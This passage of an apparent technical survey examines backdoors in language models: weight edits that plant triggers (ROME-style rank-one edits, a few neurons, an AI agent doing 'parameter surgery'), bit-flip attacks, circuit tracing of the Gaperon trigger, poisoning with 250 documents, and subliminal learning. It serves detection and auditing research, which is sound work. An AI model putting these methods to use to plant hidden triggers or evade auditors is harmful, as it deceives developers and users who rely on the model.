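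In the simpler version, this share was 0.35. Replacing the output of any one of the three feed-forward units with its average reduced the share to zero. Doing the same to the second layer's attention unit raised it to 0.44, and doing it to the third layer's lowered it to 0.08. Replacing the first attention unit's output made the model's text incoherent.

This test shows that the backdoor depends on the feed-forward units, but it can't single out the first one, because all three had the same effect. So Lamparth and Reuel also converted each unit's output directly into logits. The first and third feed-forward units shifted the prediction towards negative words, and the first had the strongest effect. After the first layer, the activations for inputs with the trigger already formed a separate cluster from those for other positive words. This cluster is evidence of an early-layer bias, although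 the first layer is a third of this three-layer model.

Lamparth and Reuel reached the same conclusion in a larger model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, where the early feed-forward units mattered most, together with the embeddings. They confirmed the location by replacing whole units with simple matrices. Such a matrix A acts on an activation h as

Ah = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂ + …,

with one term for each of a few directions a₁, a₂ and so on. Each term measures how far h points along its direction and writes that amount back, scaled by σ. By choosing the scales, the researchers could insert a backdoor, remove it or change its strength. What matters in this experiment is the small number of directions, while the number of parameters that fine-tuning changed could be very large.

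Activation patching gave inconclusive results in the small models, perhaps because replacing activations disrupted them too much. When Lamparth and Reuel kept the feed-forward units fixed during poisoned training, the small models still learned a backdoor, but learning took 50 per cent longer and the backdoor was 60 per cent weaker. This backdoor therefore seems easiest to learn in the feed-forward units, though other parts of the model can partly substitute for them.

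### Writing a backdoor into a middle layer

Researchers can also write an association into a language model's weights without further training on poisoned data. ROME, a 2022 method for changing a fact that a model recalls, edits a feed-forward matrix W in a middle layer:

W′ = W + αuvᵀ.

Here u is a vector the edit can add, unrelated to the readout direction above, v is a pattern to match and α sets the strength. For an input x to this matrix, the result is

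W′x = Wx + α(v·x)u.

The number v·x is large when x resembles the pattern and close to zero when the two are unrelated. The edit therefore works like an extra neuron that is nearly inactive on ordinary inputs. Unlike a change to the last layer, this edit adds a vector u that must pass through the remaining layers, which can change its length or direction.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) place BadEdit (2024) in this line of work because it treats planting a backdoor as a form of knowledge editing. Studies from 2025 extended such edits to triggers that are concepts rather than fixed words, and to longer free-form outputs. Zeng and colleagues note that edits spread over several layers lose exact control of the wording as the intended output gets longer.

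In 2023 the company Mithril Security used a rank-one edit, the kind in the formula above, to make the language model GPT-J-6B state a chosen falsehood while still performing normally on standard benchmarks. This shows that a deliberate shift in a middle layer can decide an answer. It doesn't show how much the later layers amplified the shift, because a builder can make the initial shift as large as necessary.

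### Single neurons in the final block

The smallest recent edits to language models are mostly near the output. Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter model that works as an agent, issuing commands to a computer. They picked neurons that contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. The model produced the planned command in at least 98.8 per cent of test cases with the trigger, and in none of the ordinary cases tested.

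In a 27-billion-parameter model, a backdoor made by changing six neurons succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 examples, and 84 per cent of the time when they used about 2,400. The number of changed neurons therefore doesn't determine how well the backdoor works. The number needed depends mainly on the length of the command and grows roughly in proportion to it, because each neuron promotes one token.

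Seven neurons also contain many parameters. Each neuron in this design has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights, so at a width of 4,096, which is common for models of this size, seven neurons hold about 86,000 weights.

The trigger can appear anywhere in the agent's context, so unmodified attention units must carry information about it to the current position before the edited neurons can respond. As in OneFlip, the attacker relies on what the earlier layers already compute.

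In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which layer to change. They gave it three small language models and a description of the backdoor, but no hint about where to make the change and no means of training the models. The agent settled on the final block in 17 of 18 runs. The trigger, a section sign (§), made the models label positive reviews as negative. On average, this worked on 99.2 per cent of reviews like those the agent had used and 97.6 per cent of reviews from another website.

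One of these edits changed a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B by altering three sets of 2,048 weights, a total of 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005 per cent of the model. This is the nearest equivalent to OneFlip in a language model, and it is also close to the output.

The task may partly explain the preference for the final block. The section sign came at the end of the prompt, where the model had to choose between "Positive" and "Negative", so the edited block could detect the trigger and influence the answer at the same position. The agent also had to judge its edits by their effects on the output, which are probably easier to predict for changes near the end of the network.

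The agent's first attempts also reacted to near copies of the trigger, such as two section signs in a row, adding 25 to 55 percentage points of error on those inputs. One would expect this from a detector based on v·x, because similar inputs produce similar activations. Several rounds of testing and revision reduced the added error to below 4 points. Making the backdoor selective took more work than making it effective, and the number of changed parameters doesn't reflect that work.

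### Single weights in models that nobody altered

Some language models contain "super weights", individual weights whose removal seriously damages the model's general performance, so a single parameter can matter a great deal even without a backdoor. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that a weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight. In five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, setting the largest weights to zero in the matrices that write feed-forward outputs back to the residual stream had no measurable effect.

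Yu and colleagues (2025) identified super weights through unusually large activations instead, and weights found this way did prove critical in the OLMo models. This fits the arithmetic of a single neuron, where setting a weight w to zero removes w × a from the sum, a being the activation it multiplies. A weight of 2 on an activation of 0.01 contributes only 0.02, whereas a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 200 contributes 100. An auditor who ranks weights by size alone will therefore miss some important ones.

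A super weight would also be a poor place for a hidden backdoor. Its activation is large on ordinary text, so changing it would harm ordinary answers. OneFlip and the edit by Zeng and colleagues instead rely on a neuron that does very little until the trigger appears.

### One bit on real memory chips

Rakin, Li and their colleagues assume an attacker who changes bits in a computer's memory while the model is running. Roy and colleagues object that on a real memory chip, such an attack usually changes other vulnerable bits nearby as well, and a single changed bit can alter a 32-bit weight by orders of magnitude.

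The tests of OneFlip used chips from three manufacturers and two classifiers of CIFAR-10 images. Before the attack, the smaller classifier, ResNet-20, had a clean accuracy of 90.2 per cent, and VGG-16 had 93.3 per cent. OneFlip worked well against ResNet-20 even on chip A, which had the fewest vulnerable bits. The table gives the other results.

| Classifier | Chip | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after the attack |
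|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | B | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-20 | C | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16 | A | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16 | B | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16 | C | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An owner would soon notice a classifier that gets almost half of ordinary images wrong. Roy and colleagues' own method accounts for the additional changes and reaches a success rate of about 90 per cent, with clean accuracy above 83 per cent on every chip. For an 8-bit ResNet-20 it changes between 70 and 86 bits, close to TBT's original 84.

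This objection weakens the claim that one bit is enough in practice for an attack through memory. It does not affect the arithmetic, and it does not apply when the attacker can edit the model's stored file, because they can then change exactly one weight.

### What a parameter count measures

The number of changed parameters measures how difficult an attack is when the attacker has to alter memory bit by bit. It matters little to someone who can edit the model file, because changing a million weights is hardly more work than changing one. The number of poisoned documents that a training-data attack needs measures a different kind of access, to the training data.

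The number of bits changed doesn't measure how much a weight changes either. Li and colleagues show that altering one bit of a weight stored as 0.75 can turn it into 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸, depending on which bit is altered. Changing the same weight to 1.4, a smaller change than to 1.5, requires altering 14 bits.

Parameter counts can also be misleading. A rank-one edit, like the single-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B, detects one pattern and writes one vector. In a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 numbers, it can change all 16.8 million of them, over 2,700 times as many as the single-neuron edit changes. But two vectors with 10,240 numbers between them describe the whole rank-one edit, which is less than twice as many numbers as the single-neuron edit needs.

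An auditor who can inspect the weights may still detect a backdoor that changes few parameters, because concentrating it in a few neurons can leave them with unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for these unusual weights without a clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4 per cent of edited models and 9.7 per cent of unedited ones. A fine-tuned backdoor, by contrast, may be spread over millions of small changes that look like ordinary training.

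The parameter count also doesn't show whether later layers amplified an early shift. To find out, researchers must measure the shift where it enters, follow it from layer to layer, and check whether the output changes when they remove it.

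## Traced circuits: following a planted trigger through a language model

Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, have followed one planted trigger from a language model's first layers to its output. They studied Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with harmless backdoors. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained the models on two to four trillion tokens and planted the backdoors so that others could study them.

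The main trigger is the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". When it follows English text, the models continue in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the training examples. In one, an English sentence about software breaks off after "large volumes", the trigger comes next, and the sentence continues in French with "de données" ("of data"). Another Latin phrase switches the output to German.

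The training data contained 25,600 examples for each trigger, each used only once. Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents. The French trigger worked on 91.2 per cent of them in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 98.9 per cent in the 8-billion model and on 99.3 per cent in the 24-billion model. The German trigger was almost as reliable.

These backdoors are convenient to trace because the trigger is public and the language of the output is easy to measure. They also entered the models during pretraining, whereas most other traced backdoors come from fine-tuning a finished model.

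### How activation patching measures an effect

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. They measured how strongly the model favored French over English for the next token by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones. This difference, LD, had a median of about 5.5 after the trigger and −0.7 without it.

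Activation patching requires three runs:

1. In the triggered run, the researchers give the model an English text followed by the trigger and record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the vectors of the trigger's tokens with random noise, and the model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one activation from the triggered run.

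If the copied activation carries part of the trigger's effect, LD rises. The recovery is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100 per cent.

The median LD in the corrupted run was about −0.9, so the full effect of the trigger was 6.4. A patch that raises LD from −0.9 to 2.3 recovers half of that effect.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the triggered run. Patching into the corrupted run shows how much of the effect an activation can restore on its own, and the reverse patch shows whether the effect depends on that activation. The two tests can give very different figures for the same component. If five components work in sequence, removing any one may stop the effect, while restoring only one may recover almost none of it. For the same reason, the recoveries of separate components need not add up to 100 per cent.

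### Gathering the trigger at the last position

The trigger takes up nine tokens, but the model predicts the next token from the last position only, so attention has to bring information about the other eight tokens to that position. To find out where this happens, Kulumba and colleagues restored the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery was low in the first layers, rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5, and then levelled off. When they restored all nine positions instead, recovery was almost complete from layer 0. All the information is therefore present at the start, and the early layers combine it at the last position.

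Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and none recovered more than about 3 per cent of the trigger's effect. The ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent. When the researchers put the trigger's nine tokens in random order, every head's effect was close to zero, so these heads do not simply respond to Latin word fragments.

The layers are less certain, because they depend on how the researchers corrupt the trigger. Random noise made the model produce repeated characters, bits of code and other nonsense in six of ten cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3, recovery was 1 per cent with noise and 47 per cent with words. The noise apparently disrupts the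 later heads so badly that they cannot use a partial signal. Nearly half of the effect may therefore be present by layer 3.

Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin phrases instead of noise. They replaced the real trigger with phrases that had the same number of tokens in each word, and compared the two runs layer by layer. Across the three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was stable by 12.5 per cent, or about layer 4. In the deeper 24-billion-parameter model it formed in the first four to seven layers, which suggests that recognising a short phrase takes a few layers regardless of the network's depth.

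The smallest model's German trigger was an exception. Its representation first appeared at a middle token of the trigger and moved to the last token only around layer 12.

### Word order

Kulumba and colleagues also tested how exact the trigger has to be. They rearranged its three words, here called A, B and C, but kept the tokens within each word in order.

| Order of the words | Trigger success rate |
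|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens was far more damaging. French tokens had higher average logits than English ones on only 12 per cent of these prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the tokens to be in order, and that the contributions of the three words then add up in the residual stream. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, this explains five of the six rows but not the full reversal, which should work as well as the others. The drop cannot be due to the first or last word alone, since C A B also starts with C and B C A also ends with A. The researchers guess that reversal puts the words at positions that later heads are not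 tuned to. An auditor who found the three words would not need their exact order.

### What the middle layers carry

After the early layers have gathered the trigger, its signal stays at the last position until the end. Kulumba and colleagues showed this with the reverse test, in which they replaced the residual stream at the last position in one layer of a triggered run with its corrupted version. This removed about 95 per cent of the effect when the corruption used ordinary words, and more than 100 per cent when it used noise, because the noise-corrupted vector pushed the output even further from French than the corrupted run had.

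This result is nearly inevitable at layer 31, since the prediction depends only on the last position's final vector. The test at layer 15 is more informative because the other eight trigger positions were still intact. Later heads could in principle have gathered the trigger from them again, but did not.

However, later heads seem to draw on the trigger's tokens again. Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to those tokens and found that layers 0 and 17 were critical. Patching the attention output of layer 17 also recovered 22 per cent of the effect on average. This figure varied widely between prompts, and follow-up tests did not explain the layer's role. Since intact trigger tokens could not repair a corrupted last position, the attention in layer 17 probably strengthens or completes an existing signal.

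The feed-forward units of the middle layers contributed nothing measurable. Patching any one of them between layers 5 and 30 lowered LD by 5 to 20 per cent of the full effect. Kulumba and colleagues do not conclude that these units suppress French, because a unit's output from the triggered run does not fit the corrupted activations around it, and this mismatch alone can produce negative values.

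To test whether the middle layers represent the triggered text as French, they then trained a linear probe for each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only at the end. Yet the French output depended on the last position's activation at all of these layers.

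The paper describes the signal as travelling in a subspace "orthogonal to the model's natural language-identity direction". Kulumba and colleagues point out that this claim has weaker support than the finding that the probes miss the signal. They computed a French direction for each layer by averaging the differences between the activations for paired French and English sentences. The 30 differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, their directions varied so much that the average is not a meaningful French direction, so the signal cannot meaningfully be called orthogonal to it.

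Directions at right angles would not be surprising anyway in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, there are also many ways to separate the 60 sentences used to train a probe, and training selects just one. The probe can classify ordinary French perfectly without using most of the directions that affect the output language.

### Readout in the last layer

The largest single contribution came from the last feed-forward unit, in layer 31. Patching its output recovered 62 per cent of the effect (standard deviation 8 percentage points across 100 prompts), or about 4 of the 6.4 units of LD. The next largest came from the attention in layer 17, at 22 per cent.

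This shows where most of the French logits are written, but not where the output language is determined. The last feed-forward unit produces this output only because its input already carries the trigger's signal. Kulumba and colleagues found that the model uses the same unit to produce French logits for both natural French text and triggered text. Disabling the unit to stop the backdoor could therefore damage the model's ordinary French.

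### Attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the trigger uses its own attention heads or the ones that normally represent the output language. To find the heads that respond to the trigger, they took runs with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first token of a French continuation became. To find the heads that normally represent the output language, they compared runs without any trigger in which the text before a French continuation was in French with runs in which it was in English.

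Across the three models and two triggers, the ten strongest heads from one search included three to six of the ten strongest from the other. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists combined) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. The shared heads were also active for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so they are ordinary parts of a multilingual model.

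The shared heads also produce similar outputs under the trigger and in ordinary text. In the head with the strongest overlap, the cosine similarity between the two average outputs was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

It is less clear that the French trigger needs these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues removed the German heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the German trigger and after ordinary German. Removing the French heads made almost no difference in the 8-billion and 24-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues think the models had several routes to French output because their training data contained so much French. Later layers could also have compensated for the missing heads through self-repair. The overlap therefore shows that the same heads are active after the French trigger, but not that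 the backdoor depends on them.

### Why probes can miss a signal that uses ordinary heads

The two studies seem to conflict at first, because if the trigger works through the model's ordinary language heads, a probe for French should detect it.

Depth is part of the answer. The heads that gather the trigger are in layers 3 to 6, while most of the heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French are in the upper part of the network. In the 8-billion model, the three that overlap most clearly are in layers 27 and 30. The range of layers where the probes miss the signal ends at layer 26. The signal could therefore pass through the middle layers in a separate form and use the same heads as ordinary French only near the output.

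The probes are also limited because they detect the language of the text so far, while the trigger's signal concerns the next token. Kulumba and colleagues trained them on sentences that were already French or already English. A triggered prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, so a probe is correct to label it English. The model may represent "French comes next" differently from "this is French" until it has to choose a token.

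The findings of Kulumba and colleagues partly conflict with those of Lasnier and colleagues. Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers and found no large effect in layers 27 or 30. The difference in methods may explain this, since they used noise and a difference in logits, while Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers and the probability of a single token. Both studies point to layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that responds to the French and German triggers alike. The two teams share most of their members and work on the same models, so even where they agree, researchers still need to check the result on other models.

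### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

A signal that one kind of probe misses may still be easy to find with another tool. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of tens of thousands. The researchers looked for features that were active on prompts containing a trigger but not on ordinary training text or plain requests to translate into French or German.

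The researchers scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else. Then they tested whether the highest-scoring features control the output. In one test, they removed the features during triggered runs and measured how much less often the model switched language. In the other, they added a feature to runs without a trigger and measured how often the model switched.

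The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, where control was strongest. The autoencoders were trained on data enriched with triggered text.

| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Switches after adding a feature | Fall in switches after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
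| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much influence on the output. The attention unit of layer 15 adds only one term to the stream, so removing the trigger from that term leaves everything layers 0 to 14 added. A feature of the stream covers the accumulated total of these additions.

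The best French result came from a single autoencoder of the residual stream. When its reconstruction replaced the real activation, 82 per cent of triggered prompts still switched to French, and removing its trigger features reduced this to 3 per cent. Not every such autoencoder worked. Another of the same size, which used about five features at a time instead of one, also contained a perfect detector, but adding a feature from it induced French in only 1 per cent of runs. Its reconstruction alone stopped the backdoor, so the researchers could not test removing its features. In a larger autoencoder, removing features cut the French rate from 89 to 28 per cent, but adding a feature induced French only 4 per cent of the time.

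German was easy to suppress but very hard to induce. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1 per cent of the training data. Removing a feature can interrupt a switch that is under way, but adding a single direction may not be enough to start one in a language the model was trained on less.

Features in the last layer behaved differently again. At layer 31 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best French feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts but also on much ordinary text, so its F1 was only 0.32. Adding it or the other selected features produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. Removing them did not stop the switch to French, and the French rate rose slightly, from 71 to 77 per cent. Linear estimates had ranked these features among the most influential on the French logits, though. Earlier layers have already determined the switch by this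 stage, and the features reflect it.

Features that affect the output can appear very early. In the smallest model, removing French trigger features from the residual stream at any layer from 2 to 8 lowered the switching rate by at least 80 percentage points. This is direct evidence that an early-layer bias is necessary for the output. A detector alone cannot provide such evidence.

Knowing the trigger gave Antoun and colleagues a large advantage over a real auditor, so they also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. At layer 15, these autoencoders still had features that induced French in 91 per cent of runs and German in 93 per cent. But their reconstructions largely stopped the triggers from working, so the researchers had no working backdoor on which to test the features. The features could be ordinary language switches unrelated to the planted phrase. The researchers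 could identify the detectors among them, which had an F1 of up to 0.91, only because they had triggered prompts to compare.

### Backdoors that seem to sit in late layers or in a few heads

Other studies place backdoors elsewhere. Lasnier and colleagues report that Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-3B with a clean one and found that attention patterns differed mainly in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that poisoned training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the trigger, and this comparison doesn't separate those changes from the trigger's effects. Comparing a real and a fake trigger within one model keeps the weights the same, so any difference must come from the input.

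Differences in late layers would not rule out an early origin. If a trigger shifts the residual stream in layer 3 and the output changes, the activations in between must also differ, and the differences may be easiest to see near the end. To locate the origin, researchers need to intervene at each layer, as the Gaperon studies do.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025; not the Yu and colleagues who studied super weights) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that a small set of attention heads carries the backdoor. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They then ranked the heads by how much each one's typical output under the trigger raised the probability of the planted answer, and removed the top 32, about 3 per cent of all heads.

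| Model | Planted behaviour | Success rate before | Success rate after removing 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label for a news story | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | A fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Compliance with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label for a news story | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance with harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% |

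The reduction of more than 90 per cent reported in the paper's summary holds for two of the six cases. In Qwen, the fixed refusal remained almost intact.

Even the partial success with Llama's fixed refusal came mostly from how Yu and colleagues counted refusals. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with new questions. After 32 heads were removed, only 65 per cent of the answers contained the exact planted sentence, which begins "I am sorry". But many of the other answers began "We are sorry" and still refused. With every refusal counted, the backdoor still worked about 99 per cent of the time. Removing heads also made the models' answers to ordinary questions worse.

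*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports larger effects for individual heads. In the layers most important to a backdoor, forcing a single head to spread its attention evenly lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 60 per cent. In Gaperon, no early head recovered more than about 3 per cent. These figures measure different things, because *Backdoor Collapse* disables a head in a working backdoor, while the Gaperon experiment restores a head in a run where the trigger is corrupted everywhere else. If a process has several necessary steps, disabling a head can have a large effect even when restoring the same head alone has a small one.

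In the small models that Lamparth and Reuel studied, the feed-forward units mattered most to the backdoor. It also required the attention heads, but these could stay as they were before poisoning.

In the fine-tuned backdoors, the state of the residual stream in the early and middle layers controls the behaviour, and changes near the output come too late. The features that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues summed the typical outputs of their 32 heads into a single vector. Adding it to Llama's residual stream at layer 5 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 85 per cent without the trigger. Subtracting it at layer 16 from runs with the trigger lowered compliance from 76 to 0.4 per cent. The vector had almost no effect after layer 27 of Llama. The replication tested this vector only on the fixed refusal, where subtracting it restored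 far fewer good answers than the original measure implied.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes to separate inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. These were at least 90 per cent accurate from layer 1 onwards, so a probe trained on triggered examples can detect the trigger in the early layers of these models. The Gaperon probes missed the signal because they had learned to recognise a language.

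### Relay or amplification

For the Gaperon trigger, the early layers assemble a signal, the middle layers pass it on with some contribution from layer 17, and the last feed-forward unit turns most of it into French logits. This does not look like a small shift that grows steadily from layer to layer. In terms of the flip condition, the last layer mainly changes the signal's alignment. The signal has little visible connection with French in the middle layers, and the last layer converts it into a vector that points towards French tokens.

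The recovery curve shows where the information is, but not whether the signal grows as it passes through the layers. When researchers restore the last position at layer 7, the remaining layers process the signal much as they do in the triggered run, so recovery would be close to 100 per cent whether those layers enlarged the shift tenfold or halved it.

The tests of single components also don't rule out that the shift grows somewhat across layers. Kulumba and colleagues regard the negative values in the middle layers as a by-product of the method, and these values could hide small positive contributions from many units. Unless the shift starts out large, some reinforcement is likely, because the residual stream grows and dilutes any shift that no layer adds to.

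None of the studies shows that the early shift is small, either. Nine tokens of unusual Latin change the last position's activation considerably, and much of that change may be unrelated to the backdoor. Researchers could isolate the relevant part using the fake triggers from Lasnier and colleagues. They could measure the distance between the activations for real and fake triggers at each layer, as a share of the stream's length, and then check whether a random shift of the same size affects the output.

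## Training-data experiments: faint signals and the layers that learn them

Gaperon's developers planted each trigger with 25,600 training examples, but far fewer can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents were rare, but each plainly showed the planted behaviour. In other experiments, every training example carries the signal, but a reader would not notice it in any of them.

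### A fixed number of documents

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each run three times.

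They then had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard the tokens of a text are to predict, so it is high for gibberish. Text was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not have this effect.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was about as strong.

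The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They fitted the attack success rate with the formula

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas might fit as well, but the dependence on n is clearly weak. A likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so it gives training little cause to change what the model does after it.

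Souly and colleagues also studied how further training affects a different backdoor, in which three Latin words switch a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. More pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Every version started with a success rate near 100 per cent, but how fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples.

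Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate for a similar backdoor to below 30 per cent. These examples imitate safety training, but they also directly counter the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have suitable examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

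### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's unrelated output. For example, the researchers tell the teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

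The signal in such data can be very faint. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) studied models that take both images and text. The teachers counted shapes in a picture and then wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. In the paper's example, a teacher with a preference for lions and a control teacher wrote the same number at 69 per cent of positions, and the overall frequencies of their numbers differed by 0.0047 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet students of the lion-preferring teacher chose the lion five to six percentage points more often than students of the control teacher.

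In some models, number frequencies alone carry much of the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in three versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. Most of the signal in the OLMo models must therefore lie in how the numbers depend on the prompt or on one another.

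### Many small pushes in one direction

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the residual stream. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations, and averaged the shift over many prompts. Adding this average to the activations has much the same effect as giving the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in a similar direction.

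Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed more than half of its preference. The student has therefore learned a systematic shift of the kind this report covers, though the shift needs no trigger and does not have to begin in an early layer.

Each training example shifts the student's activations slightly, and Blank and colleagues found that these shifts have a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example moves the student by 0.03 along this direction on average, with random variation of about 1. After N examples, the consistent part is 0.03N, while the random part grows only like √N. After 100 examples, the consistent part is 3 and the random part is about 10, so chance dominates. After 10,000, they are 300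 and about 100. This is probably part of why most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

The numbers mostly carry traces specific to the teacher's weights, so transfer is much stronger between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. It happened in 19 per cent of runs when the two Pythia models differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student.

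### Why constraints on training strengthen the transfer

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that a student picks up more of a hidden preference when training can change the student only a little. Regularisation is any constraint that discourages large or complicated changes during training. They tested three forms of it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats.

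The first was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a matrix of limited rank to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the addition has the same form as the rank-1 edits that plant a backdoor directly. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with rank-1 additions named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights could all change freely. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256.

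They also penalised the size of the weight changes. With 10,000 lists, students of rank 128 and 256 barely learned the preference without the penalty, but with it they learned the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised student of rank 8, or more strongly.

Finally, they increased the number of different lists, which makes it harder for a student to memorise them individually. With 500,000 lists, students of every rank learned the preference, and so did the unconstrained student. At the higher ranks, training on 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective than training on 25,800 lists twice.

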